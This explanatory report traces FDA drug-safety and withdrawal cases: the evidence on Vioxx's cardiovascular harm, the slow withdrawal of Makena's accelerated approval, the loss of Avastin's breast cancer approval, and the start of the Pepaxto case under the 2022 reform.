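Joseph Ross and colleagues later asked when Merck's placebo-controlled trials, taken together, would have revealed the risk. The data they needed came out only through lawsuits against the company, as MDedge reported. They pooled the records of 20,152 people in 30 trials and repeated the calculation for successive dates:

| Data available by | Risk of death or a clotting event, Vioxx relative to placebo | 95% confidence interval |
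|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

On these figures, the evidence of harm was borderline statistically significant by June 2001, more than three years before Merck withdrew the drug. It was clearly significant by the month the label changed.

Merck said that the analysis used flawed methods and reached the wrong conclusions. All of its authors had consulted for people suing the company. An earlier pooled analysis of more than 28,000 patients in 23 trials, which Bresalier and colleagues cite, found no significant increase in risk compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen.

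Ross and colleagues counted deaths from any cause and every clotting event that a trial doctor reported, while the earlier analysis counted mainly cardiovascular deaths and non-fatal heart attacks and strokes. A narrower measure includes fewer doubtful cases, but it also leaves fewer events to compare, so it can miss a real difference. In the APPROVe trial, doctors reported serious clotting events in 77 patients on Vioxx and 44 on placebo, and expert committees confirmed them in 46 and 26. The committees' review removed two-fifths of the cases but barely changed the ratio between the groups, which gives some support to the broader count.

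Ross and colleagues also already knew which drug and which side effect to examine. Anyone who tests many drugs every few months will get some false alarms. The June 2001 result would have been weak grounds for a withdrawal, but a good reason to insist on a proper trial and limit the drug's use until the results came in.

### How many people Vioxx harmed

Graham, the associate director for science in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, had started his own study after VIGOR, working with Kaiser Permanente, a health plan with more than six million members in California. The researchers took 8,143 painkiller users who had suffered a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, matched them with similar users who had not, and compared what each had been taking. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005) found that the odds of these events were 59%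 higher for Vioxx than for its main rival, Celebrex. They were about 1.5 times as high at standard doses and 3.6 times as high at high doses, though the high-dose result was based on only 18 people.

Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, gave the Senate two estimates of the extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths Vioxx had caused in the United States. He estimated nearly 28,000 based on the risk levels in the Kaiser study, and between 88,000 and 139,000 based on those in Merck's own trials.

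The 2005 paper explains how he got the larger figures. Pharmacies had dispensed about 107 million Vioxx prescriptions, 17.6% of them for high doses. Earlier studies of painkiller users suggested that between 7.9 and 12.4 in every 1,000 would have a heart attack in a year without the drug. The authors then assumed that Vioxx multiplied this rate by five at high doses, as in VIGOR, and by two at standard doses, as in APPROVe. The calculation is:

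extra cases = years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

A relative risk of five means four extra cases for each one expected without the drug, while a relative risk of two means one extra case. So if prescriptions lasted equally long at both doses, the high doses account for almost half of the extra cases, even though they made up less than a fifth of prescriptions. The estimate for the high doses depends on the 24 heart attacks in VIGOR and on the assumption that naproxen gave no protection. The method also assigns users a doubled risk from their first day on the drug, although there was little difference in APPROVe for the first 18 months. Graham and colleagues thought the risk did begin early, noting that heart attacks among Vioxx users in the Kaiser study came after an average of less than four months on the drug.

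Kweder objected that "these are not real deaths" but the product of a model with many assumptions. She pointed out that death rates in VIGOR had been equal. In APPROVe, ten people died in each group. Graham's claim that 30–40% of the victims had died is therefore the least certain part of his estimate. The range of 28,000 to 139,000 is very wide, and the true number could lie outside it.

Even 28,000 cases would be more than 400 a month over the time Vioxx was on sale. The FDA estimated that phenformin caused at most about 60 deaths a month. The comparison is rough, since one figure counts cases and the other deaths. Vioxx's harm was also harder to detect. Lactic acidosis is rare, so a doctor who saw it in a phenformin patient had reason to suspect the drug. Heart attacks are common in older people with arthritis, so no doctor could tell which ones Vioxx had caused. The harm emerged only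 when researchers compared thousands of patients.

### The dispute inside the FDA

Graham told the Senate that the FDA, as it was then organized, could not protect the country from another Vioxx. The office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, and acting meant admitting its own mistake. His Office of Drug Safety had no regulatory power and could only try to persuade the approving office. He said that managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions about high-dose Vioxx, and that one senior manager had called his study "a scientific rumor".

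Kweder confirmed that the Office of New Drugs made the final decisions, but said the two offices worked closely together and the system worked very well. She did not object to an independent safety office. She also had a scientific case for the FDA's caution. Vioxx was the only drug of its kind with a clearly proven benefit for the stomach, and in Graham's own study, its risk at 25 mg looked similar to that of naproxen and diclofenac, two older painkillers that nobody was proposing to ban.

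Graham was not always careful with his evidence. He told the senators that Study 090, a Merck trial, had found a nearly sevenfold increase in heart attacks before Vioxx was approved, but his paper the next year described the study as a post-approval trial. But he had a strong record. By his count, he had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs during his career, and only two were still on sale.

His most important criticism was that CDER treated an approved drug as safe until someone could show with 95% certainty that it was not. He compared this to refusing to carry an umbrella when the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain. To withdraw approval under the Act, the FDA needed only new evidence that left Vioxx "not shown to be safe", and VIGOR arguably provided it.

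The FDA had the power to open a case against Vioxx but chose not to. A case might not have helped much. Merck had controlled trials to offer as evidence, so the FDA could hardly have refused the company a hearing, and Vioxx would have stayed on sale while the case was pending.

### A vote to let Vioxx return

In February 2005 the FDA asked a joint meeting of two of its advisory committees about the safety of Vioxx and the other COX-2 inhibitors. The members agreed unanimously that these drugs raised cardiovascular risk, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Pharmafile's *FDA panel clears Vioxx return to market* (2005) reports that they then voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market. They also voted 17 to 13 in favor of Bextra, a similar drug from Pfizer. The panel's chairman considered Vioxx substantially worse than the others, according to Fox News' *FDA Panel*.

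The New York Times then reported, according to Managed Healthcare Executive, that ten of the voting members had recently consulted for makers of these drugs. The margin was two votes, so those members could have decided the outcome.

Vioxx never returned to the market after the vote. To resume sales, Merck would first have needed the FDA to approve a revised label, according to California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends COX-2 Inhibitors Remain on Market*. Merck's head of research hinted at the meeting that the company might bring the drug back, but Healio's *Merck stands by rofecoxib recall action* (2005) reported that Merck had no plans to do so.

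The APPROVe trial had established that Vioxx could harm the heart, but experts who accepted that result still split almost evenly on whether patients should be able to take it. If Merck had fought a withdrawal, it could have gone into the hearing with the support of about half of the FDA's own advisers.

### The powers Congress added in 2007

Congress gave the FDA more intermediate powers in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, including one over drug labels. When the FDA learns of a serious risk that it believes belongs on a label, it can notify the company, which has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why none is needed. Discussions normally last up to another 30 days. The FDA may then order the change within 15 days, and the company has 15 days to submit it. The whole process should take about three months, compared with 22 months for Vioxx.

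The FDA can also require a company to study a drug after approval if there are signs of a serious risk that routine monitoring will not be enough to assess. It can require a clinical trial only if a less demanding kind of study would not answer the question. This power would have let the FDA order the heart trial that Breaux asked about, but it would not have made the trial run any faster. APPROVe began enrolling patients in February 2000 and produced its results in September 2004, and a trial ordered after VIGOR would probably have finished no sooner.

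The 2007 Act lets the FDA restrict a drug's distribution while a trial is running. If the drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks, the agency can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, which may include these restrictions and regular tests for patients. With this power, the FDA could have controlled the 50 mg dose of Vioxx, which Graham thought it should have banned.

A company that violates these requirements faces fines, which can reach $10 million in a single proceeding if it continues after a warning. Vioxx sales brought in that much in about a day and a half. The more serious penalty is that the company may not ship the drug until it complies.

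The Act left the hearing process for ordinary withdrawals in place. The new powers may even make the FDA slower to attempt a withdrawal, since it can always try a milder measure first. Something similar happened with Rezulin, a diabetes drug that caused liver failure. It left the British market in December 1997. Graham testified that the FDA relied on ineffective risk-management measures in the United States until March 2000, while the drug brought its maker about $2 million a day.

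## Makena: twelve years from accelerated approval to forced withdrawal

The FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, in February 2011 and withdrew the approval by order in April 2023, after a contested hearing. The companies behind Makena kept selling it for four years after its trial failed. Merck had stopped selling Vioxx within a week of learning of bad trial results, but nobody claimed that Makena had hurt people on the scale of Vioxx. The dispute was about whether Makena worked at all, and what to do with the only approved drug for a serious condition once the evidence no longer supported it.

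### One trial, and a stand-in for the babies' health

A birth is preterm if it comes before 37 weeks of pregnancy. About one American birth in ten is preterm, and these babies are more likely to die or to have lasting disabilities. Makena was for women who were pregnant with one baby and had already had a preterm birth without a medical reason for early delivery. They received weekly injections from about the fourth or fifth month until week 37 or the birth.

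Makena's active ingredient, hydroxyprogesterone caproate, is a synthetic compound related to the pregnancy hormone progesterone. According to the FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022), the agency approved it in 1956 under the name Delalutin. After reviewing pre-1962 drugs, the agency kept some of its gynaecological uses approved, and its maker stopped selling it in the 1990s.

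Interest in the hormone revived in 2003, when Paul Meis and colleagues published a government-sponsored trial in 463 women at 19 American university centres. Of the women on the hormone, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. The trial's monitors had stopped recruitment early because the benefit looked so large.

The trial's investigators had expected 37% of the placebo group to deliver early and hoped the drug would cut that to 25%. Instead, about 37% of the treated women delivered early, and the placebo group did far worse. Perhaps the trial had enrolled women at unusually high risk, or the placebo group was just unlucky. FDA reviewers and outside advisers raised the question in 2006, when the first sponsor applied for approval.

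They also doubted the trial's main outcome, which was the date of birth rather than the baby's health. A later birth usually means a healthier baby, though an extra week matters much more at 27 weeks than at 36. Doctors also do not really understand why labour starts early. If it sometimes starts because conditions in the womb are bad for the baby, a drug that delays it could do harm. At the FDA's request, the sponsor went back and counted the newborns who had died or had serious complications. The rate was 12% in the drug group and 17% in the placebo group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

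The FDA's advisory committee voted 16 to 5 in 2006 that birth before 37 weeks was not an adequate stand-in for the babies' health. Most members would have accepted birth before 35 or 32 weeks, but CDER thought the results at those cut-offs were too weak for approval based on one trial. By the third and final round of review, in 2010, new research had shown that babies born between 34 and 37 weeks also faced higher risks. CDER then accepted the 37-week measure as reasonably likely to predict a benefit and approved Makena on 3 February 2011, on condition that a second trial confirm the benefit to newborns.

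### A standard treatment before there was a product

Many obstetricians were already using the hormone by then. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists had spoken well of progesterone treatment in 2003, and in 2008 it advised doctors to offer it to women like those in the Meis trial. Obstetricians got the hormone from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs for individual patients, at roughly $10 to $20 an injection.

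KV Pharmaceutical launched Makena at about $1,500 an injection, or up to $30,000 for a full course. After protests, KV cut the price by more than half, and the FDA said at first that it would generally not act against pharmacies that compounded the hormone. The episode made KV an unpopular advocate for the drug, but doctors' groups also supported it. They had recommended the hormone before anyone held an approval for it, and dropping it would have meant reversing years of their own advice. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists still backed the drug in 2020, after the second trial had failed, because it was the only option available, according to Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023).

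### PROLONG

The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, enrolled its first patient in November 2009, more than a year before the approval, and finished in October 2018. Blackwell, Gyamfi-Bannerman and colleagues (2020) reported the results in *17-OHPC to Prevent Recurrent Preterm Birth in Singleton Gestations (PROLONG Study)*. The investigators assigned 1,708 women at 93 centres in nine countries to the drug or placebo, in a ratio of two to one. The two main outcomes were birth before 35 weeks and an index of the babies' health, which counted newborns who died or had any of five serious complications, such as severe bleeding in the brain.

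| | 2003 trial: drug against placebo | PROLONG: drug against placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 310 against 153 | 1,130 against 578 |
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% against 55% | 23% against 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% against 31% | 11.0% against 11.5% |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% against 20% | 5% against 5% |
| Newborn death or serious complication | 12% against 17% (counted afterwards) | 5.4% against 5.2% |

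The FDA calculated the last figures given for PROLONG. Blackwell and colleagues reported 5.6% and 5.0%, which is slightly worse for the drug. By either calculation, PROLONG failed on both main outcomes. It also found no effect on births before 37 weeks, the measure that had justified the approval.

The trial took nine years largely because the drug was already on sale. Most of the American participants joined before February 2011. After that, a pregnant woman who wanted the hormone could get it on prescription, and had little reason to accept a one-in-three chance of placebo. The FDA had expected this and required only a tenth of the participants to come from North America. Recruitment moved abroad, and 61% of the women eventually came from Russia and Ukraine. The drug's owner also changed repeatedly, from Hologic to KV, then Lumara, then AMAG Pharmaceuticals.

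Because the FDA required a completed study, the investigators did not check partway through whether the drug was working and set no rule for stopping the trial early if it clearly was not. The results came out in 2019, about three years later than planned (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*).

### Whether PROLONG tested the wrong women

The sponsor's main objection was that PROLONG had enrolled women at much lower risk. In its placebo group, 22% delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55% in the 2003 trial. About 7% of PROLONG participants were Black, compared with 59% in the earlier trial, according to the FDA. Nine in ten PROLONG participants were married or lived with a partner, and fewer than 2% of those measured had a short cervix, a known warning sign. The review *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone* traces these differences to the weak American recruitment.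 By helping to push the trial overseas, the approval had contributed to the differences that became the company's best argument for disregarding the result.

The objection is also statistical, because a trial with fewer early births provides less information. The investigators had planned for 30% of the placebo group to give birth before 35 weeks, but only 11.5% did. CDER replied that PROLONG was still large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a 30% cut in births before 37 weeks, about the size of the effect in the 2003 trial. PROLONG's confidence interval ruled out any reduction greater than 12%.

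That answer is convincing for the timing of birth but less so for the babies' health. By the FDA's figures, the 95% confidence interval for the newborn index ran from a 32% reduction in risk to a 61% increase. PROLONG narrowly excluded the 35% reduction it had been designed to detect, but it could not rule out a smaller benefit that would still matter to parents, or substantial harm.

The objection also depends on higher-risk women responding better to the drug, and a higher risk of early delivery does not by itself imply a better response. If Makena worked only in women at high risk, the 2003 trial should have shown a larger effect in its higher-risk participants than in the others. CDER looked for this pattern and did not find it. The drug's apparent effect was similar in Black women and other women, and in those whose earlier baby had arrived before or after 34 weeks. PROLONG also showed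 no benefit in any prespecified subgroup. Among its 391 American participants, 15.6% on the drug and 17.6% on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks, a small difference in Makena's favour that is well within the range of chance.

CDER also reviewed three placebo-controlled trials of the hormone in women at high risk for other reasons (HIV, or a twin or triplet pregnancy) and five observational studies of women much like Makena's patients. None showed a benefit. The company instead cited a pooled analysis of trials of progesterone-like drugs, published in *The Lancet* in 2021, which it said supported the hormone for high-risk pregnancies. The estimated reduction in births before 34 weeks was 17%, with a confidence interval from a 32% reduction to a 1% increase. A small benefit would be consistent with most of this evidence, but the large one reported in the first trial, in 2003, would not, and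 CDER thought that result could well have been a false positive. *Progesterone therapy for prevention of recurrent spontaneous preterm birth*, a later study of minority patients, also called the first trial's findings into question.

### From the failed trial to the order

The dates below come mainly from the FDA's records of the case, especially *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023), which sets out the history. Celia Witten, who presided over the hearing, came from the FDA's centre for biological products, outside CDER.

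| Interval | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Approval (3 February 2011) to PROLONG's last visit (8 October 2018) | 7 years 8 months | Science, slowed by the approval itself |
| To the announcement of results (8 March 2019) | 5 months | Science |
| To the first advisory committee vote (29 October 2019) | Almost 8 months | FDA review and procedure |
| To CDER's proposal to withdraw (5 October 2020) | 11 months | FDA review, and the sponsor's refusal to withdraw |
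| To the sponsor's full response (4 December 2020) | 2 months | Sponsor's choice to contest |
| To the FDA's grant of a hearing (18 August 2021) | Over 8 months | Procedure |
| To the hearing (17–19 October 2022) | 14 months | Procedure, including disputes between the parties |
| To the presiding officer's report (19 January 2023) | 3 months | Procedure |
| To the final order (6 April 2023) | Two and a half months | Procedure |

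It took about eight years to find out whether Makena worked and another four to withdraw it, even though AMAG conceded in 2019 that the PROLONG trial had not shown a benefit to newborns. Under the rules for accelerated approval, that alone was sufficient ground for withdrawal.

The advisory committee's votes in October 2019 show why CDER might have hesitated. All 16 members agreed that PROLONG had failed to verify the benefit, and 13 said that the two trials together did not provide substantial evidence that the drug prevented preterm birth. But the committee recommended withdrawal by only 9 votes to 7, so at least four of those 13 did not vote for it. CDER took another 11 months to propose the withdrawal. It finished its statistical review in June 2020 and its clinical review on the day of the proposal.

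AMAG asked for a hearing nine days later and got 30 extra days to file its evidence. Covis Pharma soon bought AMAG and continued the challenge. The FDA's acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, had dealt with Makena earlier in her career, so she left the case to the agency's chief scientist, who granted the hearing after eight months. Witten spent much of the next year settling disputes over documents, drafting the questions for the advisory committee, and consulting both sides about the expertise its members should have.

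Makena's withdrawal went through the faster process for drugs with accelerated approval, which has a simpler hearing. The company chose to contest the withdrawal, but the FDA's procedure determined how much longer the drug stayed on the market as a result. Congress changed the procedure in December 2022, too late to affect Makena's case.

The hearing lasted three days. Ten of the committee's 15 voting members were practising obstetricians. The committee voted 15 to 0 that PROLONG had not verified a benefit to newborns, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena to be effective. It also voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market while the company ran another trial.

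Committee opinion on the evidence had barely changed since 2019, but members were no longer split almost evenly over withdrawal. The two committees had different members, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from studies published in between.

### The case for keeping Makena

Makena's defenders could argue, without claiming that PROLONG was a success, that two good trials disagreed and nobody yet knew why. Several committee members who voted against the drug agreed with this. One of them said that there was no proof Makena was ineffective and that the field was back where it had been before anyone studied the drug.

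Makena's defenders thought patients and doctors should decide whether to use the drug while its benefit was uncertain. A woman who had lost a baby to premature birth had no other approved drug to take. PROLONG had found no new safety problem, and deaths of fetuses and very premature infants were about as common on the drug (1.7%) as on placebo (1.9%). Someone facing a grave risk might reasonably accept weekly injections and a small chance of side effects for an uncertain benefit.

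As a compromise, Covis proposed that the FDA narrow the label to the women at highest risk while the company ran a new trial in that group. It pointed out that the FDA had left other drugs on sale after their confirmatory trials failed. One was the lung cancer drug Iressa, which eventually turned out to work in patients whose tumours had a particular mutation, a benefit that an average result across all patients can hide.

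The fairness argument was the hardest to dismiss. More than 12% of single births to Black women in the United States are preterm, compared with 7% for white women. Most participants in the successful trial were Black Americans, while most in the failed one were white Europeans. At the hearing, Milena Berhane of the Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance argued that evidence from American women of color should count for more than the lack of an effect in white European women. Another speaker quoted a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, co-written by an investigator in the 2003 trial, that urged caution before removing a drug that seemed to help a minority group at the greatest risk.

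Finally, Covis warned that withdrawal might lead women to use compounded versions, which pharmacies make under looser manufacturing rules. It also cited surveys of doctors and patients to argue that women would be more willing to join a new trial if the drug still had FDA approval.

### Why the FDA refused

The law allows but does not require the FDA to withdraw an accelerated approval when the grounds exist, so the agency had to explain why it should. Commissioner Robert Califf and the new chief scientist, Namandjé Bumpus, decided the case together. They found "an insufficient demonstration of effectiveness to balance any level of risk", as quoted in a later FDA (2024) briefing on compounding. Makena's known risks included blood clots, allergic reactions and reduced glucose tolerance. One study had also reported more cancer among people whose mothers took the hormone during pregnancy, though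 both sides regarded that finding as uncertain. None of this would have kept a useful drug off the market, but Makena had no demonstrated benefit to outweigh even modest risks.

Makena's defenders were right that PROLONG, the second trial, had not proved the drug useless. But the company had to prove that the drug worked, and after PROLONG its original evidence was no longer enough. CDER said it would not have approved Makena by any route if it had seen both trials together at the start.

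The evidence described above did not support the proposal for a narrower label, since neither trial identified a group that responded better. An earlier version of the company's high-risk subgroup had selected patients partly by how often women on placebo delivered early at their clinic. That method risks favouring the drug automatically, because it selects clinics where the placebo group did badly. At the hearing, Covis relied on a different analysis of 87 women, about 5% of those in PROLONG, using a new measure that counted a stillbirth the same as a live birth. The company called the result "hypothesis generating". CDER answered that Iressa's failed trial had at least shown a clear effect in some patients. Iressa's manufacturer also found the right group of patients only after taking the drug off the market.

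CDER argued that fairness entitled Black women to the same assurance as anyone else that an approved drug worked. It had found no sign of a special benefit for them in either trial, and Witten agreed. She added that an ineffective drug on the market could discourage companies from developing a better one. Elise Erickson, a midwife and researcher, told the hearing that race was a proxy for unequal care and living conditions, and that nobody had explained why an extra hormone would correct those. When the decision came out, Bumpus acknowledged the disparities and hoped the decision would prompt more research.

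The FDA had a strong practical argument against keeping Makena on sale during a new trial. American recruitment for PROLONG had nearly stopped once women could get the drug by prescription. The committee's patient representative said that if Makena stayed on the market, she would find a way to get it rather than risk a placebo. CDER expected another trial to take at least ten years, which would have left an unproven drug on sale for two decades or more. The FDA's suggestion that withdrawal would make a trial feasible was less certain. One committee member thought the opposite, because women might also refuse a drug that the FDA had just rejected.

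### The request for a wind-down

Covis announced on 7 March 2023 that it would withdraw Makena voluntarily, after the committee's vote and Witten's recommendation had both gone against it. Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey* says the company proposed a 21-week wind-down, long enough for a woman who had just started the injections to finish them. The delay would also have let Covis sell its remaining stock.

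CDER opposed the plan. It told reporters that a formal order would give more certainty than a promise to withdraw later, and would ensure that generic copies left the market at the same time, according to the Pink Sheet's *Makena*. Califf and Bumpus sided with CDER. They refused the request for a delay and made the withdrawal effective on the day of the decision.

In 1977, the health secretary gave phenformin users 90 days to change treatment, even though the drug was killing people. Phenformin did lower blood sugar, so patients who stopped abruptly needed a replacement. But in the FDA's view of the evidence, a woman halfway through a course of Makena lost nothing by stopping. It would also have been awkward for the agency to rule that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits and then allow five more months of sales. Daniel Aaron, a legal scholar at Harvard, told Craven that the company's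 offer was probably "just an extension of sales".

### Generics, leftover stock and compounding

The order covered eight generic versions as well as the brand. CDER had told the generics' makers in October 2020 that their approvals depended on Makena's, and none of the makers spoke at the hearing. The FDA also took all nine products off its list of approved drugs and will not accept new applications for generic versions of Makena, according to the Federal Register's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023).

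From 6 April 2023 nobody could lawfully ship these products between states, but pharmacies and clinics still had some. Califf and Bumpus left CDER to decide what to do about this remaining stock. CDER acknowledged that some doctors might keep using the limited supply already distributed, as Covis noted in its own statement. Some women could therefore finish their course without the company shipping any more.

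Many doctors had stopped prescribing Makena before the withdrawal order. Covis told the hearing that use of the treatment had fallen by 45% since PROLONG was published, a large drop for a drug that was still approved and supported by leading medical societies. Even so, more than half of the use continued for years after the trial failed.

The question of whether pharmacies could compound the drug took longer to settle. In July 2024 FDA staff recommended adding the hormone, when used to prevent preterm birth, to the list of withdrawn drugs that pharmacies may not compound, and the agency took the question to an advisory committee that October. Other products with the same ingredient remain approved for uses in women who are not pregnant, including some cancers of the womb. Doctors can still prescribe those products to prevent preterm birth, because FDA approval limits the uses a company may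 market a drug for but not the uses a doctor may prescribe it for.

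## Avastin and Pepaxto: forced withdrawal before and after the 2022 reform

The FDA has ended an accelerated approval over the sponsor's objection three times. The first was for Avastin, a cancer drug that lost its approval for breast cancer in 2011. The second was for Makena. The third, in 2024, was for the blood cancer drug Pepaxto, the first case under a shorter procedure that Congress wrote in 2022.

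### Avastin's shrinking benefit

Genentech's Avastin (bevacizumab) cuts off the blood supply to tumours. The FDA approved it for cancer of the colon or rectum in 2004 and later for several other cancers. In February 2008 the agency granted accelerated approval for using Avastin with paclitaxel, a standard chemotherapy drug, to treat one type of breast cancer that had spread.

The approval rested on one trial, E2100, in which Avastin delayed the growth of the cancer by about five and a half months but did not significantly lengthen patients' lives. The FDA's cancer advisers had voted 5 to 4 against approval. The agency thought the delay was long enough to be promising and required Genentech to confirm it in two trials already running, AVADO and RIBBON1.

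Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer drug office, set out the results in *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (2010).

| Trial | Chemotherapy given with or without Avastin | Median gain in time before the cancer grew or the patient died | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 5.5 months | 0.48 |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 0.9 months | 0.62 |
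| RIBBON1, first group | A taxane or an anthracycline | 1.2 months | 0.64 |
| RIBBON1, second group | Capecitabine | 2.9 months | 0.69 |

A hazard ratio of 0.62 means that at any given time, patients on Avastin were dying or having their cancer grow at 62% of the rate seen without the drug. All of these results were statistically significant, so the confirmatory trials had succeeded by the usual test, but the FDA objected that the benefit was too small. Pazdur wrote that Genentech could keep the approval only if the new trials showed a delay similar to the one in E2100, or longer survival, and they showed neither. About 1% of patients in the breast cancer trials had died from Avastin's side effects, and others had suffered strokes, heart attacks or severe bleeding.

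E2100's strong result may have been partly luck. Its investigators stopped the trial after 65% of the planned events, and a trial stopped early because of a striking result can easily overestimate the effect, since chance may have temporarily inflated it. The first Makena trial had also stopped recruiting early.

### The 2011 hearing

In July 2010 the advisory committee voted 12 to 1 against using Avastin for this purpose. CDER proposed the withdrawal on 16 December, and Genentech asked for a hearing a month later.

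By then, according to the hearing notice in the Federal Register (2011), the two sides accepted the same safety data and agreed that Genentech had proposed AVADO and RIBBON1 as the confirmatory trials. They still disagreed about whether a shorter delay was a benefit worth the risk. Genentech also wanted to keep the approval while it ran another trial. One argument was that Avastin might work especially well with paclitaxel, which E2100 had used, but Pazdur had found no clinical or laboratory evidence for this.

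Many patients and relatives had written to the FDA that Avastin had helped, and the agency set aside up to two hours of the hearing for speakers from outside the two parties. Pazdur had already responded to the letters in a memo, which explained that these patients took Avastin with chemotherapy, so nobody could tell which drug had caused any one woman's recovery. He accepted that some women might benefit, but the trials provided no way to identify them in advance.

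The hearing took place on 28 and 29 June 2011. FDA rules required advice from the same standing committee that had voted in 2010. This time the committee sided unanimously with CDER on every question (Karst, 2011, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*). Commissioner Margaret Hamburg withdrew the approval on 18 November in a 69-page decision.

Hamburg called withdrawal "the essential counterpart to accelerated approval", because the FDA had accepted the risk of approving ineffective drugs on the understanding that it could remove them later. In Vivo Blog's *Avastin Decision Bad for Genentech* (2011) argued that if removing a drug took a fight like the one over Avastin, few FDA reviewers would want to approve the next drug on early evidence. Slow withdrawal could therefore hurt patients waiting for new drugs and companies hoping to sell them.

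After the Avastin hearing, FDA officials wanted a faster process. Karen Midthun, who had presided over the hearing, said that it took "tremendous resources and time", according to Citeline's *Avastin's Legacy May Be Quicker Withdrawal Process For New Approval Pathways*. Pazdur called for an "easy on, easy off" mechanism and thought the Avastin process "untenable for a large number of drugs", according to the Pink Sheet's *Lessons From Avastin*. The agency was already struggling with a second case, midodrine, which it had approved in 1996 for low blood pressure on standing and proposed to withdraw in August 2010. Karst noted that more than a year after that proposal, the FDA still seemed to be putting off the hearing and had opened a public discussion about how to run the missing trials.

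### Losing one use

Avastin stayed on the market for cancers of the colon, lung, kidney and brain. Genentech lost the right to promote it for breast cancer, but doctors could still prescribe it.

Patients' access to Avastin then depended largely on who paid for it. The drug cost about $88,000 a year, according to California Healthline's *FDA Withdraws Approval of Avastin for Breast Cancer*. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, said it would keep covering Avastin for breast cancer while it monitored the issue, but some private insurers might stop.

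Makena and Pepaxto each had only one approved use, so withdrawing approval for that use took the drug off the US market. Withdrawing one of several approved uses is milder, because patients with other cancers can still get the drug. But since the drug stays on the market, the regulator cannot stop doctors from prescribing it for the rejected use.

### What Congress changed in 2022

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, part of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, became law on 29 December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, the FDA may now withdraw an accelerated approval on any of four grounds:

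- The sponsor fails to carry out a required trial with due diligence.
- The trial fails to verify the predicted benefit.
- Other evidence demonstrates that the drug "is not shown to be safe or effective".
- The sponsor distributes false or misleading promotional material.

Congress had written nearly the same list in 1997, but the reform strengthened two of the grounds. Due diligence now includes meeting conditions that the FDA sets at approval, such as enrolment targets and a completion date. For the third ground, the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* (2013) required evidence that the drug "is not safe or effective". The new wording, which the FDA's own rules already used, lets the agency withdraw approval when the evidence doesn't settle whether the drug is safe or effective.

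The larger change was to the procedure. The old law promised the sponsor an informal hearing and left the details to the FDA. The new law instead gives the sponsor:

1. notice and an explanation of the proposed withdrawal;
2. a meeting with the commissioner, or with a delegate who took no part in the proposal;
3. a written appeal to the commissioner or such a delegate;
4. an advisory committee meeting, but only if it asks for one and no committee has already advised on the withdrawal.

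The FDA must also invite public comments and publish its response. All of these steps still come before the withdrawal, so the sponsor can keep selling the drug in the meantime. The law gives the FDA no deadline for any of them.

Congress also tried to get the evidence sooner. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and sponsors must report on progress every 180 days instead of once a year (Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, *Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022*, 2023).

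In December 2024 the FDA published nonbinding draft guidance on how it would use these powers, *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024). According to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*, under the draft the FDA's centres would consult an advisory committee before proposing a withdrawal, so the sponsor could not demand a second meeting afterwards. If the sponsor loses its appeal on the evidence, the FDA generally intends to withdraw the drug unless there are "unusual circumstances". Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Recent Guidance on Accelerated Approval and Implications for Rare Diseases* (2025) describes another draft, published in January 2025, on when a trial counts as under way.

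### Pepaxto's failed trial

Oncopeptides' drug Pepaxto (melphalan flufenamide) was a treatment for multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. The FDA granted it accelerated approval on 26 February 2021 for patients who had already tried at least four other treatments. The evidence came from 97 such patients in a trial with no comparison group. Just under a quarter responded, and their responses lasted a median of about four months.

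The confirmatory trial, OCEAN, was already far along when the FDA approved Pepaxto, and Oncopeptides sent the agency the main results ten weeks later. OCEAN had randomly assigned 495 patients to Pepaxto or pomalidomide, an existing myeloma drug, each with a steroid. The median time before the cancer worsened was 6.9 months on Pepaxto and 4.9 on pomalidomide, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P=0.064). But patients on Pepaxto lived for a median of 19.7 months, compared with 25.0 on pomalidomide.

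Oncopeptides then reassessed 29 patients in the pomalidomide group and, departing from the agreed analysis plan, counted their cancers as having grown. That lowered the P value to 0.032, and the company said the trial had succeeded. It blamed the survival result on the way pomalidomide worked in different age groups. The FDA instead attributed the result to Pepaxto damaging the bone marrow and leaving patients less able to tolerate their next treatment.

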